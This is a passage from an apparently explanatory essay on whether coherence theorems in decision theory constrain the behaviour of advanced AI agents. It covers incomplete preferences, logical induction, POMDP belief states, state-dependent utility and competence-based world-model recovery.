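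Critics replied that on a looser definition there plainly are coherence theorems, and one critic proved a small example. If an agent puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another, and no series of switches that ends where it began costs it money overall, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it doesn't establish completeness. The proof assumes completeness by putting a price on every switch, as the critic had acknowledged.

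Another reply was that an agent which remembers what it has turned down will appear to have complete preferences. Once it has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, it acts as if the two options were equally good, and the more choices it has made, the fewer gaps an observer can find in its preferences. Thornley answered that coherence arguments are meant to predict behaviour, which requires saying what the preferences are about. To describe his agent as a maximiser throughout, the observer has to treat "the egg, after turning down the egg and a dollar" as a separate outcome, which is the same way a theorist could excuse Maurice's holiday choices.

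The rule works less well when the agent doesn't know which trades it will be offered. Suppose it turns down $50 in favor of a coin toss that pays $200 or nothing, and it loses. Someone then offers it $10. Whether it accepts or refuses, it ends up with less than the $50 it turned down, so the rule forbids both. Thornley excludes such cases by assuming that the agent knows its trades in advance. He adds that if an agent without this knowledge loses out, the fault may lie in its ignorance rather than its preferences. That is fair, but then an observer who sees only the loss can't tell an ignorant agent from one with circular preferences.

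Thornley's argument shows that the threat of loss gives little reason to expect advanced AI systems to have complete preferences, not that their preferences will be incomplete. He hopes developers can use this freedom to build useful agents that don't resist being shut down.

### Unfinished calculations

The laws of probability also require more reasoning than any machine can do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A consequence must be at least as probable as the statement that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

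Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give 7 a probability of 10%. If the digit is a 7, this exposes them to a Dutch book, because they would sell a ticket for 10 cents that is certain to cost them $1. But only a bookmaker who had calculated the digit could know which ticket to buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person with an uncertain opinion based on incomplete evidence doesn't seem less rational than one who avoids inconsistency by having no opinion.

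Choosing actions raises the same difficulty. Even an agent with a perfect world model may have to solve very hard problems to find its best action, such as working out the shortest route through a long list of cities (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*).

### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues replace full coherence with a weaker requirement. Their logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a slow process supplies proofs. They treat each probability as a price. If a statement has a probability of 50%, traders can buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents, and the share is worth $1 if the statement is true. The requirement is that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An efficient strategy has a running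 time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A reasoner that priced 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever would fail, because a trader could buy a share every day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents on each.

In effect, this requirement forbids only the Dutch books that a bookmaker with limited computing power could find. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet it. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. In the limit, its probabilities are fully consistent.

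Over any finite period, logical induction restricts an agent less than Bayesianism does. A logical inductor could set every probability to 0 on the 23rd day and still be a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days, so no finite record of an agent's beliefs can show that it isn't a logical inductor.

Logical induction is stricter than the laws of probability in one way, because it forbids an agent to become certain, in the long run, of a statement that nobody can prove or disprove. But this kind of open-mindedness rules out little behaviour, as the dogmatic version of AIXI showed. A logical inductor doesn't choose actions at all, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also notes that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate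 of how much computation it needs for a task. Anyone trying to predict which mistakes a particular AI system will make would need both.

### Testing promises

Bounded inductive rationality is about choices. An agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. Oesterheld and colleagues require two things of the agent:

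- In the long run, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose every decision is between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of some distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure option and predicts a reward of 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and must eventually estimate its own reward to be at least 0.6. To avoid overestimating, it must then earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, the bet pays only 0.5 on average, so it must learn to take the sure option almost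 every time, which it can do without calculating the digits.

By the same reasoning, a traveller that could always get a better reward by staying at home would give up nearly all its taxi rides, if staying at home is among the hypotheses it considers. In the long run, Oesterheld and colleagues' requirements restrict behaviour more than Bayesianism does. They require an agent to try any alternative for which a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward, whereas a Bayesian with a dogmatic prior may never try anything but its usual policy.

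But the theory gets this result by including only the reward from the current decision, so a later disaster can't deter the agent. That would be a poor design for an agent that could make permanent mistakes. Both requirements also concern only the long run, so they too allow any behaviour over a finite period.

When two such agents play a game against each other, even their long-run behavior can vary a good deal. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself by always choosing the same move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, the agents can learn to cooperate almost every time.

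### Doing without a single prior

The agent that lost 20 cents on the weather was willing to buy or sell each ticket at one price. An agent with imprecise probabilities can have different prices for buying and selling. Van Fraassen describes how to represent a vague opinion by a set of probability functions, each more precise than the opinion itself. Suppose an agent's set gives rain every probability from 40% to 60%. It might buy a $1 ticket on rain for 40 cents or less, sell one for 60 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between. It would then pay at most 80 cents for a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain together, so it can't suffer the same loss. At 50 cents it has a preferential gap, like the one between the egg and the album, because taking a penny off the price doesn't settle whether to buy.

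How much a set of probability functions restricts an agent's behaviour depends on how the agent chooses. One rule allows any action that is best under at least one function in the set. This restricts behaviour less than a single function would, because it permits everything that a Bayesian with any one of those functions could do. Evidence may not narrow the choice. For example, van Fraassen's most thorough agnostic gives a hypothesis every probability from 0 up to the probability of its consequences, and remains just as vague after any evidence.

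A more cautious rule is to choose the action whose worst expected payoff is highest. In the earlier choice between Left, Right and Wait, suppose Wait pays 0.4 in both worlds. For an agent that considers every probability for the two worlds, the worst expected payoff of Left or Right is 0, so it waits. However, no single prior makes waiting the best choice. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between Left and Right, it does that instead.

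Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends this cautious rule to agents that learn and act over time. It is meant for agents that can't hold a complete model of a world much larger than themselves. A hypothesis may describe only part of the world, such as every second light in a sequence, and the agent prepares for the worst that the hypothesis allows elsewhere. When the agent updates, it keeps track of how well it would have done if the evidence had been different, so that a plan it made beforehand remains the best one. This may make infra-Bayesianism a better theory of learning, but it still allows every policy that Bayesianism allows, including that of an agent that believes in the combination lock, because a single prior is just a set with one member.

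## What becomes of preferences over states when the state is hidden?

Under Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem, an agent can count as incoherent for choosing differently in two states that offer the same options. That is fair if the agent sees the whole state, but if part of it is hidden, an agent that is behaving sensibly can also count as incoherent.

### Two doors and one prize

Suppose the building with a front door, a side door and two rooms now contains a single prize, worth 10 to the agent. The agent starts out thinking the prize is equally likely to be in room A or room B. If it comes in by the front door, it sees scuff marks outside room A. It thinks such marks are four times as likely if the prize is in A, so its probability for A rises to 80%. If it comes in by the side door, it can't see the marks, but it sees a guard's chair outside room B. It thinks the chair is four times as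 likely if the prize is in B, so its probability for A falls to 20%.

| | Probability that the prize is in A | Expected utility of going to A | Expected utility of going to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front door | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Side door | 20% | 2 | 8 |

The agent therefore goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door. If rooms count as outcomes, these choices reveal inconsistent preferences, and the only utility function that fits them gives both rooms the same value. Under that function, either room would be an equally good choice, although the agent has good reason to go where it does.

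If holding the prize counts as the outcome, both choices are optimal. Holding the prize is equally good whichever door the agent used, so the final state doesn't need to include a record of the route, though it did when the building had two prize rooms.

But even after we change the outcomes, the agent's choices are consistent only if we judge them by the probabilities it had when it made them. Suppose the prize is in fact in A. From the front door the agent ends up in A with the prize, and from the side door it ends up in B with nothing, though it could have reached either ending from either door. If we apply the theorem's test to these final states, we have to conclude that the agent doesn't care whether it wins.

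### Turning probabilities into states

From the 1960s on, researchers in control theory and operations research worked out a standard way to handle hidden states, which is to convert a POMDP into an MDP whose states are the agent's probabilities. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) splits the agent into two parts. One keeps a belief state b, which gives a probability b(s) to every world state s. The other chooses an action using only b.

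After taking action a and observing o, the agent's new probability for a world state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × [the sum over s of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)] / P(o | b, a).

The sum in brackets is the probability that the action has brought the world to s′, and the rest of the formula applies Bayes' rule. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot starts out equally likely to be in any of those three. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. After it tries once and doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 10%, 45% and 45%. After a second attempt with the same result, they are 10%, 16.4% and 73.6%.

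The belief state contains everything in the agent's past that bears on where it is now, so remembering more would not help it to choose. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) credits Karl Johan Åström with showing this in 1965. It means that the agent can plan backwards from the end, as in the number game, but over beliefs. If only the final state matters,

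V(b, T) = the sum over s of b(s) × u(s),

and at earlier times

V(b, t) = the largest, over actions a, of the sum over o of P(o | b, a) × V(b′, t + 1),

where b′ is the belief state that follows from a and o. This has the same form as the equation for a visible state, except that the agent has to average over what it might see.

Converting a POMDP into an MDP over beliefs preserves the value of the original problem, including what the agent loses by not seeing the state. *From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability* (Kori and Watanabe, 2026) gives a small POMDP in which two states look the same. The best policy earns 2 on average, compared with 2.5 if the agent could tell the two states apart. The MDP over beliefs also has a value of 2.

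Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that this scheme appears to reward the agent for merely believing it is in a good state. They answer that the beliefs come from a correct model of the world, so the expected reward is the true one. That answer doesn't cover the taxi traveller who believes in the eccentric millionaire. The traveller's belief state has a high value while the traveller gets steadily poorer. Still, the traveller can't plan to make itself better off by becoming more optimistic, because its possible posteriors must average to its prior.

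### Why the proof fails

Wentworth and Lorell's proof gives every earlier world state a value, the utility of the best final state the agent can reach from it. When the state is hidden, a world state no longer has such a value. Suppose the prize is in A and the agent is standing between the two rooms. Its position is worth 10 if it has seen the scuff marks and 0 if it has seen the chair, because after seeing the chair it will walk into the wrong room. If we included the agent's memory in the world state, each state would again lead to a definite result. But the agent still couldn't choose by comparing the values of world states, because it doesn't know which one it is in.

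*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* also mentions that an agent might use the state to store information. For example, a forgetful agent might find out where the prize is, chalk a cross on the right door, and later follow the cross. If the agent can see everything, the cross doesn't change which final states it can reach or which one it will choose, so the proof gives the building the same value with and without the cross. For the forgetful agent, the cross is worth several points, even though it doesn't care about chalk itself. Someone who watched it mark door A one day and door B another might think it had inconsistent preferences about chalk.

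Agents can benefit from such marks even if nobody designed them to. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that another observation came earlier. In their example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded knows that she has seen that page unfolded before. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, one can delete at least one observation from that history without losing any information about what comes next. They also trained simple learning agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent that could see the shortest path marked on the ground earned more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than an agent without a visible path did with 64.

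In Wentworth and Lorell's setting, the agent has no memory apart from the state. They note that deriving a Bayesian agent would probably require adding memory, so that the agent's choices could depend on everything it had seen. Without memory, an agent has to act the same way in all places that look alike, and it can get stuck in a loop. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that such an agent may do better if it sometimes acts at random. An agent that maximises expected utility over its belief states never needs to act at random. So random behaviour that looks irrational may only be a way of coping with poor memory.

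### Paying to look

When the state is hidden, the agent also has a reason to take actions that change only what it knows. Suppose a caretaker in an office near the front door will, for $1, tell the agent where the prize is, and each dollar is worth 1 to the agent. If it goes straight to room A, it can expect 8. If it visits the office first, it is certain to get the prize and ends up with 10 − 1 = 9. The detour is worthwhile at any price below $2.

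To an observer who tracks only the agent's position and money, this looks like the taxi loop, because the agent walks to the office, walks back and is $1 poorer. Four times out of five, the caretaker says that the prize is in A and the agent does what it would have done anyway, so most single runs look like a waste of money. The payment makes sense only because, one time in five, the agent would otherwise have gone to the wrong room.

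Kaelbling and colleagues give a harder version, now a standard example. An agent stands in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The agent gains 10 if it opens the door with the reward, loses 100 if it opens the door with the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening reveals the tiger's correct side 85% of the time. At even odds, opening a door is worth −45 on average. After hearing the tiger once on the left, the agent is 85% sure the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door is still worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After hearing it twice on the left, the agent is 97% sure, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. If the game goes on indefinitely, with later rewards discounted, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the difference has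 to be five.

An agent can follow this policy by keeping a running count. It will behave just like a Bayesian, even though it stores no probabilities and does no calculation resembling Bayes' rule.

POMDPs don't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. As Kaelbling and colleagues say, most actions do some of both. For example, a robot arrives later if it stops to ask the way, and it learns that it was in a dead end if it crashes into a wall. An observer therefore can't set the information-gathering actions aside and test the rest for consistency.

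### What an observer who knows the beliefs can rule out

Some behaviour is still inconsistent if the observer knows the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent goes to room A when it gives A a probability of 20%, to B at 50%, and to A again at 80%. Let x be how much better it is to be in A than in B if the prize is in A, and let y be how much better it is if the prize is in B. At probability p, the advantage of going to A is

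p × x + (1 − p) × y.

A's advantage over B is linear in p, so the advantage at 50% is the average of the advantages at 20% and 80%. If A is at least as good as B at 20% and 80%, it must be at least as good at 50%. An agent that then picks B at 50% must be indifferent between A and B at all three probabilities. The argument doesn't depend on x and y, so it applies even to an agent that dislikes prizes.

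Another constraint is that free information can't make the agent worse off in expectation, since it could always look and then ignore what it saw. This follows from the shape of the value function V. For a fixed plan, expected utility is a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two states) over the agent's probabilities. V follows whichever plan is best at each point, which makes it convex, or bowl-shaped, as Smallwood and Sondik proved for problems with a fixed end. The value of an average belief is therefore never greater than the average value of the beliefs that evidence might lead to. An agent that paid the caretaker $1 to keep quiet would violate this constraint, provided that hearing the answer had no other effects. *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses the convexity of V to help neural networks solve POMDPs.

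Both constraints have real content and concern final states, but they take the agent's beliefs as given. Wentworth and Lorell write that under uncertainty one would ideally derive the agent's probabilities along with its values. There is an obstacle to doing so even when the observer sees every choice the agent could make.

### The same choices from different beliefs

Before the agent has seen either clue, it gives each room a probability of 0.5, and finding the prize is worth 10 in either. Now consider a rival explanation of its choices, in which it gives room A a probability of only 0.2:

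| | Prize in A | Prize in B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, first explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of finding the prize | 10 | 10 |
| Probability, rival explanation | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Utility of finding the prize | 25 | 6.25 |
| Probability × utility, either explanation | 5 | 5 |

The rival multiplies every utility by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in worlds where the prize is in A, and by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in worlds where it is in B. "Every utility" includes the utility of a dollar. In general, if p and q both give every state a positive probability,

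the sum over s of p(s) × u(s) = the sum over s of q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(s),

because q(s) cancels. Here u(s) stands for the utility of whatever the action brings about in state s. Every action has the same expected utility on both sides, so no choice between actions can tell the two explanations apart. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that q can be any such distribution. One can always describe the agent as thinking that all the states are equally likely, for instance.

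New evidence doesn't help tell the two explanations apart if, in each world, a clue has the same probability under both. At the front door, the first agent's probability for A rises from 50% to 80%, and the rival's rises from 20% to 50%. But the rival cares four times as much about worlds where the prize is in A, so, like the first agent, it finds room A four times as attractive as room B. It would also pay the caretaker in the same circumstances as the first agent would.

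David Lewis's exchange of ordinary worlds for bubble worlds required pairs of worlds in which the agent had the same evidence. This one works on worlds the agent can easily tell apart, and it leaves the agent with quite ordinary beliefs and desires, such as caring more about a prize in one room than in another.

Restricting utility to final states blocks the rival explanation only if the final state is the same wherever the prize was. If the agent is still in the room, holding the prize in A and holding it in B are different final states and can have different utilities. If the agent has left the building and the prize looks the same wherever it came from, there is only one final state, with one utility. The observer then has to be sure that the agent draws no finer distinction.

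### Savage's assumption

Savage's theorem seemed to derive a unique set of probabilities from an agent's choices, but the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. His axioms don't imply that. They require the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and multiplying all the utilities in one state by 2.5 doesn't change their order. A rival explanation can therefore use different probabilities and rescale the utilities in each state to compensate. Every act keeps the same expected utility, so the rival explanation fits the same preferences and the axioms don't exclude it.

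The economist Edi Karni objected to this in *Probabilities and Beliefs* (1996), arguing that state-independent utility is a tacit convention and that probabilities derived using it need not represent what the agent believes. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had made a similar criticism in 1990. In their example, which Baccelli retells, a dollar will be worth one euro if a trade agreement holds and half a euro if it collapses. Someone has no preference between winning $100 if the agreement holds and winning $100 if it collapses. If we assume that a dollar is equally useful to her either way, we infer that she thinks the two events are equally likely.

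But she is also indifferent between receiving €100 if the agreement holds and €50 if it collapses, because those are the same two bets. If we assume that a euro is equally useful to her either way, she thinks a collapse is twice as likely as the agreement holding. Both calculations take utility to be proportional to money. Her preferences haven't changed, but the probability depends on which currency the observer assumes is equally useful to her in both outcomes, and the axioms don't determine which one to choose.

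In other cases nothing is plausibly constant. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, recall a letter in which the economist Robert Aumann described to Savage a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He may still prefer a $100 bet on her survival to a $100 bet on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him without her. An observer who applied Savage's method would conclude that he was optimistic about her chances. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows how large this error can be, with an example in which the usual method assigns a probability of 90% to an event that the agent thinks only 10% likely. The method goes wrong because payoffs matter 81 times as much to the agent if the event happens.

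Karni and colleagues conclude that this "undermines the foundations of Savage's program". *The shape of incomplete preferences* likewise calls the assumption arbitrary and untestable, because a difference in how much payoffs matter affects choice in exactly the same way as a difference in belief.

Several remedies use more than the choices that Savage considered. Karni and Schmeidler proposed asking people to rank hypothetical lotteries that determine the state as well as the prize. The husband could then compare having $100 and a living wife with having $100 and a dead one. According to Baccelli, Robert Nau would simply accept the beliefs that people report. The economist Jacques Drèze considered cases in which the agent can influence which state occurs. For example, the agent in the building might be able to decide where the prize goes and know where to find it. If the first explanation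 is right, it wouldn't care, but if the rival is right, it would want the prize in A, where it is worth 25 instead of 6.25.

This last test shows why the choice of explanation can matter in practice. Two agents may behave identically when they can't influence the important facts, but differently once they can. Many economists have thought that beliefs can be identified from choices only when agents have such influence. Baccelli disputes this, and argues that the problem is less severe for some agents that don't maximise expected utility. That would be a difficulty for coherence arguments, because the expected utility maximisers they predict would be the agents whose beliefs are hardest to recover.

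### Do different pasts lead to the same place?

Hidden states also matter for the argument that reversible physics turns every preference into a preference about the distant future. One reply in the discussion of the theorem was that no real agent sees every air molecule, so a model at that level of detail has to be a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process).

Another reader added that different paths may always lead to different states in the real world, but any model of the world will treat some of those paths as leading to the same state. A small hand movement might measurably change the weather through the butterfly effect, but the agent can't predict how, so it can't move its hand to bring about that particular change.

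The MDP over beliefs makes this more exact. If the agent at the tiger's doors hears the tiger once on the left and once on the right, in either order, it is back at even odds. The two histories may leave the air in the room permanently different, but they lead to the same belief state, so the theorem's reasoning applies again from there. If the agent listens after one order and opens a door after the other, with the same number of steps left, both choices can be optimal only if they are equally good. They aren't at the stated payoffs, so this agent is making a mistake.

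An observer can still recast an agent's wish never to use its little finger as a wish about the state of the world in 2050. The agent can act on this wish without predicting where any molecules will be, because it knows that keeping its finger still is enough. But then it keeps track only of its finger, and the reference to 2050 doesn't affect its choices.

Limiting utility to features that the agent could detect would exclude such wishes, but it helps only if the observer knows how the agent's map merges paths. An agent that thinks the order of the sounds is informative won't return to even odds after hearing one on each side. In the combination lock, the correct button depends on every colour shown so far, so no two sequences of lights leave the agent with the same beliefs about what to press next. An observer who is free to choose the agent's map can choose one that never merges paths.

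## Which further assumptions would give the argument content?

An observer who is free to attribute any beliefs to an agent can always find some that make its behaviour coherent, even if the agent cares only about the final state. To limit this freedom, defenders of coherence arguments have proposed assuming that the agent has accurate beliefs, that it cares only about certain kinds of thing, that its beliefs and desires are simple, that it is good at reaching goals, or that it was graded on outcomes during training. Each assumption rules out some behaviour, but none of them follows from a coherence theorem.

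### Calibrated beliefs

An agent is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the many separate events it considers 70% likely occur. In a 2019 online discussion of what utility functions can exclude, one reader argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has force when the agent's probabilities are the true ones, or when they are well calibrated and reflect everything the agent knows about its surroundings. An observer then has to explain the agent's choices using those probabilities.

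In the game with three lights and two buttons, fixing the agent's beliefs can rule out most policies. Suppose that only the last press affects the outcome. Pressing left at the last light leads to Good 90% of the time and pressing right leads to Good 10% of the time, whatever colours the lights showed. An agent that knows this and prefers Good must press left at the last light after all eight colour sequences, and one that prefers Bad must always press right there. For the first two presses, the agent can choose either button in each of six situations, which gives 2^6 = 64 policies for each preference. Only 128 of the 16,384 deterministic policies therefore fit a utility function that distinguishes Good from Bad, whereas all 16,384 did when the observer could choose the beliefs.

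We have some reason to expect a capable AI to be calibrated. Developers often train systems to make predictions, and a system graded by a scoring rule like the Brier score does best on average by reporting the true frequencies. A system with badly wrong expectations will also fail at many tasks.

But calibration alone is a weak condition. The traveller at the unmarked kerb must name the right city to get a taxi. If it wakes in Berkeley on half of all mornings and always gives Berkeley a probability of 50%, it is perfectly calibrated, though it ignores the fog. It gets a taxi half the time, while a traveller that used the fog would get one on 70% of mornings. The reader therefore added that the beliefs must use all the agent's information. To apply that condition, the observer has to know what information the agent has.

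A good record can also include a mistake with serious consequences. An agent that gives a probability of 99% to each of a hundred unrelated claims should, on average, be wrong about one of them, and that mistake could be about whether the eccentric millionaire exists. The record leaves out forecasts about actions the agent never takes, so it can't show the mistake in the version of AIXI that expects hell if it disobeys.

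Calibration also doesn't help if outcomes are whole histories, because Shah's recipe works under every world model. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah points out that in a deterministic world the axioms require only transitive preferences over outcomes, since there are no real lotteries to rank. He has since argued that if advanced AI is dangerous, it would also be dangerous in a deterministic world that it could predict perfectly. It would be strange if transitivity alone could establish that AI would be dangerous in such a world.

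### Limiting what the agent may care about

The same discussion began with a proposal to restrict utility functions to a particular class. The Allais gambles show why the choice of class matters. The two common preferences conflict because the same sums appear in both pairs of gambles. But if the agent faces the pairs at different times, and its utility for money can change freely in between, the conflict disappears. A single free variable of this kind can make any choices count as coherent.

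Even assuming that an agent cares only about money rules out less than it seems to. The agent might have very different utilities for £1, £1.01 and £1.02. If every new offer involved new sums, an observer would never see its choices contradict each other.

An obvious remedy is to require utility to vary smoothly with a few resources that last and keep roughly the same value over time. Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives saved fits. Suppose the administrator spends $1 million on a treatment that saves one life and turns down another that would save ten for the same price. That is wasteful under every utility function that increases with lives saved, so an observer doesn't need to know which one the administrator has.

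Smoothness is not essential, though. In the proposal's example, someone cares only about the denominator of a number in its lowest terms, and so prefers 5/9 to 3/4 but is indifferent between 5/9 and 1/9. Most everyday choices would look arbitrary if this were a preference about money. But if the person could only multiply their bank balance by various fractions, the preference would restrict their choices considerably. So whether a class of utility functions constrains an agent depends on what the agent can do. For every function in the class, the available actions must affect how much utility the agent can expect. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the observer must still explicitly exclude the uniform utility function.

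Another participant suggested allowing utility to depend on history but requiring consistency about duration. If an agent prefers an hour in one state to an hour in another, it should also prefer three hours in the first to three hours in the second. That would block Shah's recipe, but it would also exclude someone who prefers an hour at a party to an hour of reading, but three hours of reading to three hours at the party.

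One might expect an AI to fall within some such class because people tend to judge results by a few simple features and build machines to improve those features. A difficulty, acknowledged in the proposal, is that an agent with a utility function outside the class can dismiss any demonstration that it is wasting money.

The more serious gap is the lack of assumptions about the agent's beliefs. The combination lock example used a utility function with only two final states, Good and Bad, which is about as restricted as a class of utility functions can get. The hospital administrator may likewise believe that the treatment they paid for saves twenty lives.

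### Simple beliefs and simple desires

One might dismiss a belief in a lock with a different combination for every sequence of colours because it is complicated. On this view, treating a system as a maximiser is worthwhile only if a short description of its beliefs and utilities accounts for what it does. For example, "it knows the rules of chess and wants to win" helps to predict a program's moves in positions nobody has seen before, while a list of the program's moves would be much longer and wouldn't help. One defender of utility theory predicts that simple utility functions will explain the behaviour of highly capable AI agents better than simple policies will, and thinks this already works for people in unusual situations when they have time to think.

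Real agents do have to be fairly simple. With 300 lights instead of three, a policy must cover 2 + 4 + … + 2^300 situations, or about 4 × 10^90. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so no machine could store a separate random choice for each situation.

But a policy can be simple without having a sensible purpose. One of Shah's examples is an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A. A utility function that rewards such actions is just as short. Shah does think an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, since the function would have to be fairly simple. That expectation depends on how the agent works inside, which its behaviour alone doesn't establish.

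There is also a general difficulty. Suppose we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces something:

1. Take a policy whose shortest program has length L. To describe a lock that opens only for that policy, we need that program and a fixed amount of text about locks. So some pair of beliefs and utilities explains the policy with a length of L plus a constant.
2. Now take any pair under which the policy is the only optimal one. In a finite problem, a fixed program can work out the policy from the pair. So the pair can't be shorter than L by more than another constant.

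The simplest explanation of a policy is therefore about as long as the policy's description, so preferring simple beliefs and utilities amounts to preferring simple policies, up to a constant. If the constant is large enough to matter, the result depends on the choice of programming language, which was also the problem with AIXI's prior.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a related result in 2018 about agents that may be irrational. Their observer knows an agent's whole policy and explains it by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns reward functions into policies. Some planners choose perfectly and others make mistakes. At least three explanations fit any policy:

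- The agent plans perfectly and gets a reward for doing exactly what the policy does.
- The agent always does the worst thing it can, and gets a penalty for doing what the policy does.
- The agent ignores its rewards, which are always zero, and follows the policy anyway.

Each explanation is only slightly longer than the policy, and no explanation can be much shorter, since it has to reproduce the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation we would regard as correct is probably longer. If the taxi traveller wants to keep its money but gets confused, for example, the correct explanation must also specify which of its choices are mistakes. A preference for simplicity would then favour one of the three bad explanations. We also can't use it to distinguish an agent that is good at getting what it wants from one that is equally bad at avoiding what it hates.

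Assuming that the agent plans perfectly would rule out the second and third explanations, but not the first, which is Shah's recipe again. The assumption also makes poor predictions in practice. From a short description of the rules of chess and the goal of winning, it predicts flawless play, which would take far more computation than any machine can do.

### Competence at many goals

A more promising assumption is that the agent succeeds at a wide range of tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can question such an agent can use its choices alone to work out how its environment behaves.

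They model the environment as an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent picks actions by a deterministic policy that depends on the goal it is given and on what has happened so far. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

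To see how the method works, suppose a taxi from San Francisco reaches San Jose with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks down before leaving. The observer doesn't know this and can only set goals for the agent. It offers the agent a choice:

- wave its left hand now, and succeed if at most k of its next 100 rides from San Francisco reach San Jose
- wave its right hand now, and succeed if more than k of them do.

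The agent can't influence the taxis, so it should wave whichever hand goes with the more likely result. When k is 50 it waves its right hand, and when k is 95 it waves its left. If it chooses perfectly, it switches hands at k = 90, so the observer concludes that about 90% of rides arrive.

In general, if P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the observer's estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

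Each ride counts as two steps, boarding and the result, so with the wave, the taxi goal has a depth of 201. The error in the estimate is then at most 0.03 for a perfect agent, and at most about 0.095 for an agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. Deeper goals make the estimate more accurate.

This is different from what Savage did. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random, but this wouldn't show that the agent had learned anything about the world. Their own theorem doesn't assume that the agent satisfies any axioms of rationality. An agent that believed in the combination lock would fail as soon as someone gave it goals that required different presses.

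The theorem fits AI systems better than many coherence results do, because developers train these systems to follow a wide range of instructions. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals.

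The theorem requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent mistakes, such as ending up in the hell that kept AIXI obedient. It also allows large relative errors about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, its error bound at depth 201 is about 0.003, so the agent might treat the event as impossible or as four times as likely as it is. An agent could be wrong about a rare disaster or a rare millionaire and still be competent at nearly everything. For agents that consider only the immediate result of their next action, Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover anything about the probabilities.

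A further gap for coherence arguments is that the theorem concerns what the agent has learned, not what it wants, because its goals come from someone else. If an agent pursues only one goal of its own, the observer can't offer it the series of choices that the method needs.

Richens and colleagues describe a variant that deals with beliefs. If the agent is competent only by the standard of its own world model, which may be false, the same questions recover that model with the same limit on the error. An observer could use this to discover, rather than guess, that the traveller believes in refunds. The observer would have to assume that the traveller has a world model and plans fairly consistently with it, but not that the traveller satisfies Savage's axioms.

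### When the competent agent can't see the state

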